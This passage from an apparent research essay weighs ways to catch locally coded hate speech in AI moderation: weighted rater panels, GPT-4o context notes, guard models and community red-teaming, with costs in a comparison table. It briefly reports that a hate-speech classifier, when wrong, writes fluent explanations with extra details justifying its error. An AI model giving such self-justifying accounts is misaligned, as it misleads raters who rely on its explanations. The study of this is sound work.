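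A short quiz on known local codes might be a better basis for the weights than demographics. It would also reduce the risk of giving one side of a conflict more votes because of its identity, although people who know a code can still lie about it.

Predicted jurors have a further weakness, because the system never asks them about the new post. If nobody in the dataset ever rated a post that called people "umbrellas", the simulated juror from that town has no past rating to draw on. As with juries in debates, someone on the panel must have the knowledge, but here that person must also have shown it in earlier ratings.

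### Explanations written by a model

A language model could add a note about "madoadoa" before the rater in Toronto judges the comment. Park and colleagues built such a system, in which GPT-4o looks for phrases in a comment that may depend on local knowledge, searches the web for them and writes a short note. It is instructed to give only objective context and not to say whether the comment is offensive.

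Three people from outside Korea judged 12 comments without the notes and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% (8 of 36 answers) to 61% (22 of 36). The first figure is below chance because the raters could answer "I don't know". Some of the gain may have come from seeing the comments a second time. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67% to 92% when it received the notes.

The gain was less consistent in the larger trial of 171 comments. The full system was right on 75% of the comments that depended mainly on cultural facts, slightly less than GPT-4o without notes (78%). It did better than GPT-4o alone on comments that depended on sentiment or internet culture.

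A wrong note could do more harm than no note. *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) offers some evidence of how convincing a wrong reading can be. Annotators wrote a harmful and a harmless interpretation of each of a set of Chinese memes, in about 30 words, and three reviewers rated how persuasive they were from 1 to 5:

| | Harmful reading | Harmless reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful memes | 4.79 | 3.92 |
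| Harmless memes | 3.27 | 4.71 |

Correct readings were more persuasive on average, but harmless readings of harmful memes still scored nearly 4. They were also more persuasive than harmful readings of harmless memes, which suggests that explaining away a real harm is easier than inventing one. A rater who saw only the harmless reading might well accept it. People wrote and polished these interpretations, so scores may differ for text written by models.

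Models seem to produce explanations that justify their mistakes. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested a system that detects hate speech in English, French and Greek and explains its decisions. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation tended to include extra details that justified the error. Annotators rated the content of these explanations lower, but the writing could still be fluent, so a rater can't rely on clumsy wording to spot errors.

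People don't always follow such explanations. In a small check by Leiter and colleagues, only 4% of a model's explanations of cultural errors persuaded annotators to change their choice. But the researchers had told annotators to look up unfamiliar cultures in reliable sources, and a rater with hundreds of items has little time for that.

The safest design is probably to keep the facts separate from the verdict, as Park and colleagues did, and to show the source of each fact. Showing a harmful and a harmless reading side by side might also help. None of this helps if the model takes "spots" literally and writes no note. A rater who is used to seeing notes may then think the missing note means the word is safe. Defining types of cultural error in the model's prompt would probably help only slightly.

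### Cost and dependence on noticing

The repairs differ most in whether they can reveal a harm that nobody has yet noticed:

| Repair | Main cost | Evidence | Must someone notice the problem first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community red-teaming | Experts and annotators in each country | 1,335 accepted flags at one event, but no error rate | Less than for most, since participants go looking |
| Routing when judges disagree | Low, since readers see few cases | 31 of 38 errors never reached a person | Yes |
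| Routing by place or random sample | Readers' time, mostly spent on harmless text | Arithmetic only | No |
| Expert rubrics | High to write, low to apply | Judges within 10 to 13 points of experts when told what the errors were | Yes, the expert who writes the rubric |
| Guard model trained on translations | Computing, with no community readers | F1 from 64 to 84, mostly from translation | Yes, in the original English data |
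| Guard model trained on local posts | Labeling a few thousand texts | Recall from 56% to 94% on its own test | Partly, since other tools choose what readers see |
| Weighted panels | Raters from every relevant group | No test on coded threats | Yes, at least one panel member |
| Explanations by a model | Low | Accuracy from 22% to 61% on 12 comments, but wrong readings can persuade | Yes, the model |

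The main objection to any repair that needs community readers is that it is hard to staff. IMDA's event used an average of six experts per country for a half-day of testing. At six experts per language, Africa's 2,000 or so languages would need about 12,000 people for one session, and a language can contain many communities. IMDA calls the work very resource-intensive and is looking for ways to automate it, which would return much of the judging to models.

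Companies can save readers' time by not assigning them harms that models already recognize in many places. When Joshi and colleagues trained their guard on four languages instead of two, its F1 for harmful prompts across 17 languages rose from 79 to 84, and training on 12 languages added only one more point. Plain requests for help with a crime apparently don't need a new team for every language. Readers could then concentrate on local codes, starting where missing one would be most dangerous. The Rift Valley before an election would be a high priority, even if few of the company's users live there.
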